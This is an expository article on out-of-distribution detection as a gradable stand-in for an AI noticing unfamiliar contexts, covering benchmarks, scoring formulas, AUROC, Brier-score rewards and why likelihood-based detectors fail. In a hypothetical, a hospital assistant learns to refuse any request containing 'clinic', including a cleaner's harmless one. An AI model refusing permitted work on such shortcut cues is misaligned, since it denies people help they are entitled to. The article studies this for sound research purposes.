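# Out-of-distribution detection as a checkable proxy for recognizing unfamiliar context

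## What does it mean for a model to notice an unfamiliar context?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of telling whether an input to a machine-learning model comes from the same source as the model's training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), dates the term to 2017. The motivation was that classifiers tend to assign every input to one of their training categories, often with high confidence, even when none fits. A food classifier should reject a user's selfie instead of naming a dish, and a driving system should warn the driver and hand over control when it encounters a kind of object that wasn't in its training data.

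OOD detection also bears on the broader ability to recognize that a situation is unfamiliar and that different rules of conduct may apply. That ability is hard to grade when training a model, because people would first have to agree on what the right conduct is. The correct answers in an OOD task are known from the start, because whoever builds it knows which inputs came from a different distribution.

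Suppose an assistant learned its work in an office where everyone is allowed to see everyone's calendar, so it tells anyone who asks where a colleague is at a given hour. Its owner then installs it in a hospital. The calendars look much the same, but an entry now reads "Hale, oncology, 15:00", and the person asking where Hale is at three could be a ward nurse, Hale's employer or an estranged relative. The assistant must notice that the context has changed and work out who is allowed to see what.

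### Noticing, judging and finding the norm

Recognizing an unfamiliar context takes three steps. The assistant first has to notice a difference between the hospital's inputs and the office's. It then has to judge whether the difference matters, and most differences don't. The hospital books people at four in the morning and uses a 24-hour clock, but neither fact affects privacy, while the presence of patients' names does. Finally, it has to identify the norms that now apply, meaning the standards for what someone may, must or should do in that setting. If this hospital lets staff see only the appointments of patients in their own care, an assistant that knows the rule can answer questions about Hale's appointments from Hale's nurse and refuse them from Hale's employer.

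Each piece can fail while the others succeed. An assistant might flag every hospital request as unfamiliar and still read out appointments. It might recognize an important change, that patients' names are sensitive here, but guess the norm wrong and refuse the operating list to the theatre nurse who needs it. An assistant that is secretive by habit might treat the estranged relative correctly without noticing that anything had changed, and someone who graded only that reply would give it full marks.

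### Wisdom as the management of strategies

Research on human wisdom offers a vocabulary for this. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, in *Imagining and building wise machines*, an opinion article that appeared in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026 after circulating as a preprint, treat wisdom as a set of strategies for intractable problems, meaning problems that do not yield to analytic techniques such as optimization. They list seven ways in which a problem can be intractable:

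- The values at stake have no common scale (incommensurable).
- An outcome would change the preferences of the person choosing (transformative).
- Nobody can enumerate the possible outcomes (radically uncertain).
- The result depends heavily on starting conditions (chaotic).
- The underlying process changes over time (nonstationary).
- The situation lies far beyond experience (out of distribution).
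- Finding the best answer would take infeasible resources (computationally explosive).

"Far beyond experience" is a stricter test than the statistical one. If the hospital exports its calendars in a new file format, every entry comes from a different source than the training data, and a detector might well flag the entries even though coping with the new format takes no wisdom.

In this account, a wise agent uses two kinds of strategy. Object-level strategies produce candidate answers to the problem. They include rules of thumb ("tell people what they ask"), causal stories about how a situation will play out, and formal tools such as risk scores. These often conflict, as "tell people what they ask" conflicts with "keep personal matters private" in the hospital. The agent uses metacognitive strategies to manage the object-level ones by seeking missing information, settling conflicts and checking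 that the outcome is not absurd. Johnson and colleagues name six metacognitive strategies; the first three in the table are mainly about knowledge, and the other three are mainly about other people.

| Strategy | Meaning in Johnson and colleagues | Applied to the hospital assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | Awareness of what one does and does not know | Recognizing that office experience is a poor guide to patients' appointments |
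| Scenario flexibility | Considering the various ways events could unfold | Working out what follows if the caller is Hale's employer |
| Context adaptability | Identifying what makes a situation like or unlike others | Seeing that a staff rota resembles an office calendar and a clinic list does not |
| Epistemic deference | Willingness to defer to others' expertise | Accepting the records officer's ruling |
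| Perspective seeking | Drawing on several perspectives | Finding out how patients and nurses each regard a disclosure |
| Viewpoint balancing | Recognizing and integrating divergent interests | Weighing a nurse's need for speed against Hale's privacy |

Context adaptability seems to be the closest match to recognizing an unfamiliar context, but it requires more than detecting unfamiliarity. An agent with this ability can identify the features that make the hospital "comparable with or distinct from" the office. An OOD detector only scores how unlike the training data each input seems, without identifying those features or separating the relevant ones from the rest.

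The article's medical case shows the same gap. Daphne, a world-class cardiologist, consults a junior colleague who knows more about a patient's history, and Johnson and colleagues classify her situation as out of distribution. On their analysis, she shows intellectual humility when she recognizes that she does not understand the symptoms, and perspective seeking when she calls on the colleague. She shows context adaptability only afterwards, when she considers whether this patient's unusual situation limits the relevance of what the colleague knows. Finally, she defers. Merely recognizing "this is outside what I know" is therefore part of humility. A novelty label, the answer key's record of whether an input came from the familiar source or another one, is a better candidate for checking that recognition than for checking context adaptability.

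### Where "perspectival metacognition" comes from

Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, and Johnson and colleagues call their six strategies *perspectival* metacognition. They take the phrase from Grossmann, Weststrate and colleagues (2020). That paper, *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World*, came out of a July 2019 meeting in Toronto where wisdom researchers tried to resolve their disputes over what wisdom is. Igor Grossmann, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, co-wrote both articles. *The Science of Wisdom by Igor Grossmann*, an episode of the podcast Journal Entries, quotes the 2020 definition as features of "meta-comprehension and meta-reasoning" that apply to solving problems with consequences for other people. *The Important Difference Between Psychologists' Labs and Real Life* (Glück, 2020) lists the components as considering different perspectives, balancing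 divergent interests, appreciating the broader context of an issue and knowing the limits of one's knowledge.

The second half of the 2020 model, moral aspirations, covered balancing one's own interests with those of others, pursuing truth and an orientation toward shared humanity. The 2026 article acknowledges that concern for others is central to most models of wisdom, but its proposals for machines focus on the metacognitive half. In the hospital, an assistant with only that half could be excellent at seeing how the nurse, the patient and the employer each view a request, but have no reason to protect any of them.

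Kristjánsson, Fowers and colleagues (2021), in *Phronesis (practical wisdom) as a type of contextual integrative thinking*, make a version of this objection to the 2020 model. They argue that taking other people's perspectives shows how those people see a matter, but not which view is most appropriate. They call perspectival metacognition, as the model describes it, "inert, unmotivated, and unmotivating". Their own account starts from moral sensitivity, the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation, which is close to what the assistant needs when it judges whether a difference matters. Glück objects more mildly that the model describes wise reasoning, especially in the laboratory, and may not cover everything that wise behavior requires in real life. Both critiques concern humans and attribute much of the problem to emotion, so they may not fully apply to software.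 But software can also read a situation correctly and fail to act on that reading, as the assistant does when it flags the hospital as unfamiliar and then recites Hale's appointments.

In the 2026 article, Johnson and colleagues also distinguish perspectival metacognition from strategies such as monitoring memory and checking reasoning, which improve performance on well-structured tasks "with clear accuracy criteria". They reserve the perspectival kind for value-laden social problems that require coordinating several partly incompatible standpoints. OOD detection has a very clear accuracy criterion, so it belongs with the well-structured tasks. It may still exercise one part of perspectival metacognition, plausibly noticing, but a high score would not show that a model has the whole skill.

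### Distributions and the ways they shift

In this literature, a distribution describes how likely each possible input is to occur with each possible correct answer. Researchers write it as P(X, Y), where X is the input and Y is the answer. The training distribution is the one that produced the model's training examples. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the usual formal definition, in which new data are in-distribution when P(X, Y) is the same as in training and out-of-distribution when it differs. For the assistant, X is a request along with the calendar the assistant can read, and Y is the proper response. Nobody can write down P(X, Y) for office life, so in practice "same distribution" means that the data come from the same source.

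Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), that leaves the probability of each answer given the input, P(Y|X), unchanged. For example, hospital staff write "theatre" where office staff wrote "meeting room", but the right way to find a free hour is the same. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines semantic shift as the appearance of classes absent from training. A request to order a blood test would be a semantic shift, since office scheduling has no such category. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent axes and illustrates them with examples from driving. A bicycle is a semantic shift for a system that has no concept of bicycles. Nightfall is a covariate shift, since the categories may be familiar even though the system could perform worse.

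Researchers also expect different behavior in the two cases. Yang and colleagues observe that researchers more often use covariate shift to test whether a model keeps working, while detection tasks mostly look for semantic shift, where the model should decline to predict. The standard division therefore reflects what the task's designers decided in advance about which differences matter.

The hospital's main difficulty fits neither definition well. The assistant can receive the same question, "Where is Hale at three?", in both buildings, and questions about someone's whereabouts are a familiar category. Only the proper response has changed, which is a change in P(Y|X). *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* defines semantic shift by the relationship between input and target, which seems to cover this case, but the definition by new classes excludes it.

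Suppose the inputs had exactly the same distribution in the office and in the hospital, and only the right answers differed. A detector that sees only the input x computes some score s(x). Since x has the same distribution in both places, so does s(x), and no threshold on the score could separate hospital requests from office requests better than chance. In real hospitals, drug names and ward numbers usually surround the request, and a detector can pick those up. It is then detecting cues that accompany the change in right answers, so its usefulness depends on how reliably the two occur together.

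### The appeal of an answer key

Verifiable feedback is a training signal that a program computes by checking an output against a known answer, so nobody has to judge the output's quality. Arithmetic problems allow this kind of feedback, and so does out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. For example, a developer can mix office requests with hospital requests, record the source of each, and check the model's classifications against that record. The classifications would then serve as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for recognizing an unfamiliar context, which is harder to measure.

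Johnson and colleagues' criticism of ordinary training helps explain why such a stand-in would be useful. Training typically minimizes a loss, a number that measures how far a model's outputs are from the desired ones. They note that the loss applies to the outputs and not to the reasoning behind them, whereas metacognition concerns how a model chooses its approach. An output "may please a human judge for the wrong reasons". Suppose graders reward the hospital assistant for withholding patients' appointments. It may learn who is entitled to see what, or it may learn to refuse whenever the word "clinic" appears. Both earn the same reward until a harmless request includes that word, such as a cleaner asking which clinic rooms are empty. They write that a system that learned in this way would often emulate a wise person's decisions without being metacognitively wise itself. One remedy they propose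 is to train the choice of strategy separately from its execution. A novelty label suits that idea because it can be used to grade an intermediate judgment, whether the setting is familiar, without a panel on hospital ethics.

The label does not resolve the complaint, though, because "unfamiliar" is itself an output that a model can also reach for the wrong reasons, for instance by spotting the file format of the hospital's calendar export. The label does narrow the target and make grading easy and consistent. Work on machine metacognition has made a similar trade-off. Johnson and colleagues note that existing benchmarks focus on whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, which is far easier to measure than perspectival skills but does not capture the richness of everyday problems.

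How useful out-of-distribution detection is as a proxy depends on two questions. The first is whether it gives feedback on noticing unfamiliar contexts or rewards a model for finding incidental marks of where the data came from. The second is what it misses about norms, since an assistant that always judged novelty correctly would still have to work out whether it may answer Hale's nurse.

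## How does a novelty-detection task produce a checkable answer?

The test gives the assistant a mixture of office and hospital requests. A detector scores each request by how unfamiliar it seems, and a program compares the scores with the record of where each request came from.

Most of the research uses images instead of calendar requests, but the method is the same. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) set the pattern by reusing datasets that others had built for other purposes. Earlier work on anomalies often relied on low-quality or proprietary data, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). Hendrycks and Gimpel trained one classifier on handwritten digits, then tested it on new digits mixed with handwritten characters, printed letters, black-and-white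 photographs and random noise. For text, they trained on film reviews and used product reviews as the unfamiliar data. They also split single datasets, for instance by training on 15 newsgroup subjects and treating five others as unfamiliar.

### Deciding what counts as foreign

Building a careful benchmark takes more than mixing familiar and foreign images. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) provides a common test for about 40 detection methods. One of its tasks uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories such as birds and trucks. The classifier trains on 50,000 of these images, and another 9,000 form the familiar part of the test. The foreign part has a "near" group, which also shows distinct objects, and a "far" group of digits, textures and scenery. Some foreign datasets contained the familiar categories, so the benchmark leaves out 1,203 images from one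 and 1,305 from another. It also excludes two popular foreign datasets because resizing had left visible artifacts in them, and a detector could succeed by spotting those.

The benchmark also uses separate foreign categories for training, tuning and testing, which its previous version did not always do. A detector trained on the test's foreign categories is doing ordinary classification, so its score is weak evidence of how it would handle anything new.

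The answer key does not always label an input by the dataset it came from. A blurred photograph of a dog may come from a different dataset than the training images, but Zhang and colleagues count it as familiar if "dog" is one of the classifier's categories. They call a test that includes such images full-spectrum detection. The assistant's builder would similarly have to decide whether an office request in an unusual date format counts as office or unfamiliar input. The program can check answers equally well under either choice.

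An image's origin can also be a poor guide to its content. The usual familiar set for large image benchmarks is the validation set of ImageNet-1K, which has 50,000 photographs in 1,000 categories. A recent relabeling effort could not assign 2,597 of them to any category. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) had two annotators examine each of these images independently, with a third joining when they disagreed. The annotators confirmed that 655 images showed something outside the 1,000 categories. One was a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, which ImageNet had labeled an electric ray. Another 962 images contained a listed category, and the annotators could not settle the remaining 980. An answer key based on origin would mark all 2,597 as familiar. The 655 confirmed errors are only 1.3% of the validation set, so the usual key is mostly right.

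Large models are harder to test because outsiders often do not know what was in the training data. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *OODBench* that labeling by unseen category fails for vision-language models, which learn from vast collections of images and text with no fixed list of categories. They instead use several models to find objects that weakly match their images, and people then check the selection. Those labels depend on the judgments of models and annotators, not on a record of where each image came from. The builder of a test for the office assistant could avoid this by defining "familiar" narrowly, for example as the office records used to adapt the assistant to its job. The label would then be reliable, but it would describe novelty relative to those records, not to everything the underlying model was trained on.

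### Four ways to score an input

A detector assigns each input x a single number, s(x). In the formulas below, a higher number means a less familiar input, although several of the original papers use the opposite sign.

**Maximum softmax probability** is the baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed. A classifier produces one raw number, called a logit, for each category, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The score is the largest of these probabilities with its sign reversed:

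s(x) = −max_k p(k | x)

The method relies on a classifier's tendency to be less confident when no category fits. The probability can still be misleading when taken at face value, since the digit classifier gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. But familiar digits usually scored even higher, and the method needs only a difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

**The energy score** comes from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. With f_k(x) as the logit for category k, and in its simplest form, it is:

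s(x) = −log Σ_k exp(f_k(x))

This score keeps information about the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards. If every logit falls by 5, the softmax probabilities stay the same, but the energy rises by 5. Liu and colleagues give an example in which a familiar photograph and a foreign image of a digit received nearly identical top probabilities, 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. Energy remains a common starting point. *TriScore* (2026) keeps the formula but first subtracts each category's average logit, because some categories receive large logits on familiar data regardless of the evidence in a particular image.

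**Mahalanobis distance** uses the network's features, the list of numbers h(x) that it computes just before its final layer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, calculate the average features μ_c of each category c and a shared covariance matrix V, which describes how the features usually vary around those averages. The score is the squared distance to the nearest category:

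s(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ V⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

A foreign input should land far from every cluster of training examples. Multiplying by V⁻¹ makes a deviation count for less in directions where familiar inputs vary a lot.

**Perplexity** suits text. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens:

s(x) = exp(−(1/N) Σ_i log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}))

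Text gets a high score when the model gives its tokens low probabilities. Suppose a model trained on office calendars splits "Hale, budget, 15:00" into three tokens and gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The perplexity is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4. If "oncology" replaces "budget" and has a probability of 1/2,048, the perplexity rises to 32. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) uses perplexity per token because the total probability of a text depends on its length. *Multi-Level Knowledge Distillation for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Text* (2022) uses the logarithm of the same quantity, which ranks texts in the same order.

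All four scores have known weaknesses. For example, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) reports that the perplexities of familiar and unfamiliar texts overlap heavily. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), Li, Lu and colleagues dispute that a classifier's confidence or features measure novelty at all.

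### From scores to alarms

To act on a score, a system needs a threshold λ. It flags the input if s(x) ≥ λ and lets it pass otherwise. Liu and colleagues set the threshold using only familiar data, so that a large share of familiar inputs pass. If that share is 95%, the false positive rate is 5% by construction, as long as the familiar data stay the same. The detector's recall, the share of foreign inputs it catches, is unknown until someone tests it on a foreign source.

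AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, lets researchers compare detectors without choosing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three familiar office requests score 1, 2 and 4, and two unfamiliar hospital requests score 3 and 5. The hospital request scores higher in five of the six office–hospital pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

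AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) prove in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* that two scores have the same AUROC for every possible pair of sources exactly when one is a strictly increasing function of the other. Perplexity and its logarithm therefore give the same AUROC.

Researchers also report FPR@95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, but they differ on which inputs count as positives. Zhang and colleagues treat foreign inputs as the positives, so their figure is the share of familiar inputs that a detector flags when its threshold catches 95% of the foreign ones. Liu and colleagues, like Rozumnyi and colleagues, treat familiar inputs as the positives, so their figure is the share of foreign inputs that a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones. Swapping the roles does not change AUROC,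 but it can change FPR@95 considerably.

### Why most alarms can be false

A good benchmark result can overstate how well a detector will perform in use, where novel inputs may be much rarer. For example, on a test with 25,000 familiar and 25,000 novel inputs, a detector with 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate correctly flags 23,750 novel inputs and wrongly flags 1,250 familiar ones, so 95% of its flags are correct.

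Now suppose it monitors 1,000,000 inputs, of which 1,000 are novel:

- It flags 95% of the 1,000 novel inputs, which gives 950 true alarms.
- It flags 5% of the 999,000 familiar inputs, which gives 49,950 false alarms.
- Of its 50,900 flags, 950 are right, or about 1.9%.

If the assistant consulted the hospital's records officer about every flag, the officer would deal with more than 50 false alarms for each correct flag. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the flags to be correct at the same recall.

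AUROC does not reveal this problem because it compares one foreign input with one familiar input, however rare foreign inputs are. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also report the area under the precision–recall curve, where precision is the share of flags that are right. In one of their news tasks, only 4.5% of the stories were foreign inputs. The AUROC was 0.92, but the area under the precision–recall curve, with foreign inputs as the positives, was 0.56. The precision–recall figure depends on the test's mix of inputs, so it predicts performance in use only if that mix is realistic.

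### Turning the label into a reward

The same answer key can also train a model. Let the novelty label z be 1 for a foreign input and 0 for a familiar one, and have the model report a probability q that the input is foreign. A program can then compute the reward:

R = 1 − (q − z)²

A report of 0.8 scores 0.96 if the input is foreign and 0.36 if it is familiar. The squared gap (q − z)² is the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of probability forecasts. Developers already use it to train language models. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model for a correct answer and subtracts the squared gap between its stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The paper extends the method to several answers at once and applies it to medical diagnosis, among other tasks. The calculation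 is the same here, except that the model forecasts where an input came from rather than whether its own answer is correct.

The square matters because it makes honest reporting the best policy. Suppose that, given everything in the input x, the true probability that it is foreign is p. The expected reward is:

E[R] = 1 − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

The model's report affects only the last term, which is zero when q = p and reduces the reward otherwise. If p is 0.8, reporting 0.8 earns 0.84 on average, reporting 1 earns 0.80, and reporting 0.5 earns 0.75. A reward of 1 − |q − z| would teach the model to exaggerate, because its expected value is highest when the model reports 1 for anything more likely foreign than not.

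The value of p depends on how the builder made the test. Let π be the share of foreign inputs in the mix, p_out the probability of this input under the foreign source, and p_in its probability under the familiar source. By Bayes' rule, the best report is:

q* = π·p_out / (π·p_out + (1 − π)·p_in)

Bitterwolf and colleagues derive the equivalent formula for the probability that an input is familiar. They show that an ideal classifier trained to separate the two sources would output this probability.

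Suppose that "Where is Hale at three?" makes up 2% of office requests and 8% of requests on a hospital ward, and that the test contains equal numbers of each. Then π = 0.5, p_in = 0.02 and p_out = 0.08, so the best report is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8. If the builder had taken the foreign requests from a warehouse, where this question makes up 0.5% of requests, the best report would be 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.01) = 0.2. A model that learns perfectly will therefore report that the question is probably foreign in one test and probably familiar in the other, even though the office and the reward formula are the same. The feedback is exact, but it depends on which foreign data the builder chose.

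The best report also depends on the mix of requests. If only one request in 1,000 came from the ward, as in the earlier count of alarms, the best report for the same question would fall from 0.8 to about 0.004. A developer who knows the real proportion can correct for this, because changing π shifts all the reports without changing their order. But a different foreign source can change the order, and adjusting the threshold won't fix that.

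A detector that never sees foreign data still makes an implicit choice about what counts as foreign. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that ranking inputs by their probability under the familiar source is equivalent to separating that source from uniform noise, in which every possible input is equally likely. By the same reasoning, for texts of equal length, perplexity under an ideal model of office requests is the best score for telling those requests from random strings of tokens. Hospital requests are nothing like random strings, so this guarantee does little to help the assistant recognize them.

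### How the choice of foreign data shapes the results

Older benchmarks often paired a familiar dataset with a very different one, and detectors now do well on them. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) describes performance on the conventional tests as saturated. It compares nine methods based on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. With ImageNet as the familiar dataset and unfamiliar images from three common datasets, all nine had AUROCs between 0.90 and 0.95.

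Their replacement, ImageNet-X, takes both its familiar and its foreign images from ImageNet. They grouped ImageNet's 1,000 categories under 558 parent categories and split each group between familiar and foreign, giving each side 500 categories and 25,000 test images. A Dalmatian, for example, is familiar and a Great Pyrenees is foreign. Because all the images come from the same collection, a detector is less able to exploit differences in image style or quality. The AUROCs fell to between 0.67 and 0.81, and the method that had done best on the common datasets dropped to eighth of nine.

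OpenOOD v1.5 reports similar results with a different set of methods. On ImageNet-1K, the leading method without extra data augmentation reached an AUROC of 0.96 on the far group but only 0.78 on the near group. Scores also depend on whether blurred or restyled images count as familiar. Counting them as familiar reduced the near-group AUROC for maximum softmax probability from 0.76 to 0.61. Detectors often flagged these images, which was now an error under the answer key.

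Rozumnyi and colleagues used their 655 mislabeled ImageNet images as an out-of-distribution test set. These images are hard to detect partly because people had already mistaken them for members of the familiar categories. The table shows results for one strong classifier, using whichever of 21 detectors did best on each test set and measure.

| Foreign images | Foreign images accepted when 95% of familiar ones pass | AUROC |
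|---|---:|---:|
| Plants from iNaturalist, a nature-photo dataset | 1.2% | 0.998 |
| NINCO, a set checked for familiar objects | 16.9% | 0.967 |
| IN1k-OOD, the hardest older set in the comparison | 48.2% | 0.833 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 0.842 |

The last two rows also show why one measure is not enough. Fi-ImageNet-1k has a slightly better AUROC than IN1k-OOD, but far more of its images get past the detector at the chosen threshold.

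Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested detectors that were given a description of the foreign data. They used models that compare an image with written category names, and flagged an image if it matched a list of foreign names better than the familiar ones. With one such model, SigLIP2-g, the best detectors without a list accepted 71.8% of the foreign images. Using a list of close relatives of each familiar category, suggested by another AI model, reduced this to 51.3%. When the researchers supplied the correct names of the 522 foreign categories, it fell to 6.0%. So the model could already distinguish most of the foreign images from familiar ones, but it needed the correct foreign names to do so. A developer who has collected the hospital's requests can supply that kind of information during training, but one who has only the office's records has to guess which workplace will come next.

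## Do standard detectors measure unfamiliarity?

Most standard detectors measure something that tends to accompany unfamiliarity. Li and colleagues sort them into two families and argue that neither tests whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. Methods that use a classifier's probabilities or logits, such as maximum softmax probability and energy, measure the classifier's uncertainty about which familiar label fits. Feature-based methods, such as Mahalanobis distance, measure how far the input's internal representation is from those of the training data.

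Suppose the office assistant contains a classifier that sorts requests into bookings, cancellations and questions. To sort them well, it has to represent whether a request adds, removes or looks up an entry, but not whether the entry is a budget meeting or a cancer clinic. The hospital request "Cancel the blood test" may therefore look like a typical cancellation and get a confident label. The office request "Hale can't make Friday, try Monday" is ordinary, but it fits two categories and may get an uncertain label. Both families of detectors could fail to flag the hospital request, and the first could also flag the office request.

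### Features that leave out the difference

Li and colleagues trained a small classifier on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it learned to tell apart with 95% accuracy. They then showed it dogs. The features of the dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats, because training had not rewarded the network for separating the two. Mahalanobis distance distinguished the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

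The errors might come from the distance formula rather than the features. To find out, they trained an "oracle", a simple linear classifier, on the features of both familiar and foreign images, then tested it on new images from the same sources. A real detector has no access to the foreign images, so the oracle's remaining error approximates the error that no detector could avoid with those features, though a nonlinear classifier might do somewhat better. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from categories outside the usual 1,000, the oracle still made errors with every model. With the largest, a version of DINOv2 trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect.

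The oracle also did much better than the real detectors, so the features contained useful information that the scores did not use. Mahalanobis distance uses every direction in the feature space, although only a few may separate the familiar data from a given foreign source. Li and colleagues used both familiar and foreign images to find the directions in which the features varied most, and kept the number of directions that gave the best detection. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average across four ImageNet classifiers.

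Directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection there but made it worse on images of textures and on nature photographs. Similarly, a developer who tuned the assistant's detector on hospital requests might make it worse at recognizing requests from a law court.

### Uncertainty about the label

Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct. Classifiers are less certain about these images, even though they come from the same source as the training data. When Li and colleagues tested how well uncertainty-based methods separate these images from ImageNet-OOD, the methods reached an AUROC of only about 0.6.

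The opposite error, accepting unfamiliar inputs as familiar, is also common. A small network trained on cars and trucks labeled dogs as trucks as confidently as it labeled real trucks. Across 14 larger models and three unfamiliar datasets, maximum softmax probability accepted an average of 66.5% of the unfamiliar images at a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar ones. Li and colleagues found the same problem in a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. With thresholds again set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, each of four uncertainty scores accepted at least 95% of sentence pairs from a dataset of image captions and between 83% and 88% of pairs built from Wikipedia questions.

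Some researchers hope to solve this by isolating epistemic uncertainty, the part of uncertainty that comes from having too little data to settle on one model. Li and colleagues object that this part shrinks as familiar data accumulate. With unlimited office requests as data, the assistant would have no uncertainty left about how to classify them, but hospital requests would be just as unfamiliar as before. In a small experiment with airplanes, dogs and trucks, adding familiar data made this kind of detector worse.

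### Why modeling the familiar data is not enough

Another approach replaces the classifier with a generative model trained to estimate p(x), the probability density of the familiar data. Inputs with low density, or low likelihood, would count as unfamiliar. The proposal dates to at least 1994, and it seems to address the right question.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that likelihood can fail badly as a measure of unfamiliarity. They trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, and then measured its likelihood for new images in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits, while photographs of house numbers, a kind of image absent from the training data, averaged 2.389. The model thus assigned much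 higher likelihood to the unfamiliar kind of image. The same thing happened with two other types of generative model and several other pairs of datasets. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images.

Nalisnick and colleagues could explain the gap for a simplified version of Glow by the location and variance of the two datasets and the curvature of the model. A one-dimensional example shows how variance alone can produce it. If familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and foreign inputs have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.1, the foreign inputs cluster where the familiar density is highest. Even a perfect model of the familiar data would have an AUROC of about 0.06, far worse than guessing.

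Li and colleagues use a similar example to show that a better model can be a worse detector. Familiar inputs have mean 0, foreign inputs have mean 2, and both have standard deviation 1. With the correct density for the familiar data, the AUROC is about 0.86. If the model wrongly places the familiar mean far below zero, the AUROC rises to about 0.92, the highest that any score can reach here. The wrong model treats larger inputs as less familiar, which is the best ranking when the foreign inputs have the higher mean. Li and colleagues found the same effect in real features, where making a density model fit ImageNet less well steadily improved its detection of ImageNet-OOD.

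Each case is missing the density of the foreign data, p_out. In the formula for the best report, the probability that an input is foreign depends on the ratio p_out/p_in, so p_in alone does not determine it.

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) adds that a density depends on how we measure the input. Suppose the brightness x of familiar images lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x. An image with brightness 0.1 has a density of 0.2 and looks unusual next to one with brightness 0.9, which has a density of 1.8. If we record y = x² instead, we lose no information, but every image has a density of 1, so none looks unusual. The ratio p_out/p_in does not have this problem, because the change of scale multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels out.

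Text avoids the problem of scale because a sequence of tokens has a probability instead of a density. A related problem remains, which Li and colleagues illustrate with breeds of dogs and cats. Suppose half of all office requests name one of 1,000 clients and the other half name one of ten meeting rooms, with each name equally common within its group. A request about a particular client is then 100 times less probable than one about a particular room, though both are routine. Client requests could therefore have higher perplexity than hospital requests that happen to use familiar room names. To avoid this, a detector would need to treat all client names as one kind of thing, but the office data alone do not determine which details to ignore.

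### Attempts to repair likelihood

*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) calls the original finding the "likelihood paradox" and lists several attempts to fix it, including likelihood ratios and corrections for image complexity. Another is typicality, which tests whether an input resembles the samples the model would usually produce, rather than whether the input is probable. For example, in 10,000 dimensions, almost all samples from a standard normal distribution lie about 100 units from the origin. The origin has the highest density, but samples almost never land near it, so a typicality test flags an input there.

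*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) reports that such a test solves many of the difficult cases, but that results for the same pair of datasets vary drastically between generative models. Li and colleagues object that the choice of what to compare is arbitrary. If the test used the average coordinate instead of the distance, it would rate the origin as perfectly typical and a point with every coordinate equal to 1 as highly atypical, even though that point lies exactly 100 units from the origin.

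Another score uses diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. A detector adds noise to an input, has the model restore it, and measures the error, on the assumption that the model restores familiar images better. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) shows that the reverse can be true, because the error also depends on how easy an image is to restore. In its example, familiar data lie on two parallel sheets, and foreign data lie halfway between them. Heavy noise hides which sheet an input came from, so the model predicts a point near the middle, which gives foreign inputs a smaller error than familiar ones.

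Their own method adds a measure of how strongly the network's intermediate features react to small changes in the input. Across all 12 ordered pairs of four image datasets, it averaged an AUROC of 0.897, compared with 0.584 for a diffusion model's plain likelihood. But it scored only 0.544 when CIFAR-100, a set of everyday objects and animals, was the familiar data and celebrity faces were the foreign data. An earlier method, DiffPath, scored 0.887 on that pair but only 0.328 when house numbers were familiar and faces were foreign.

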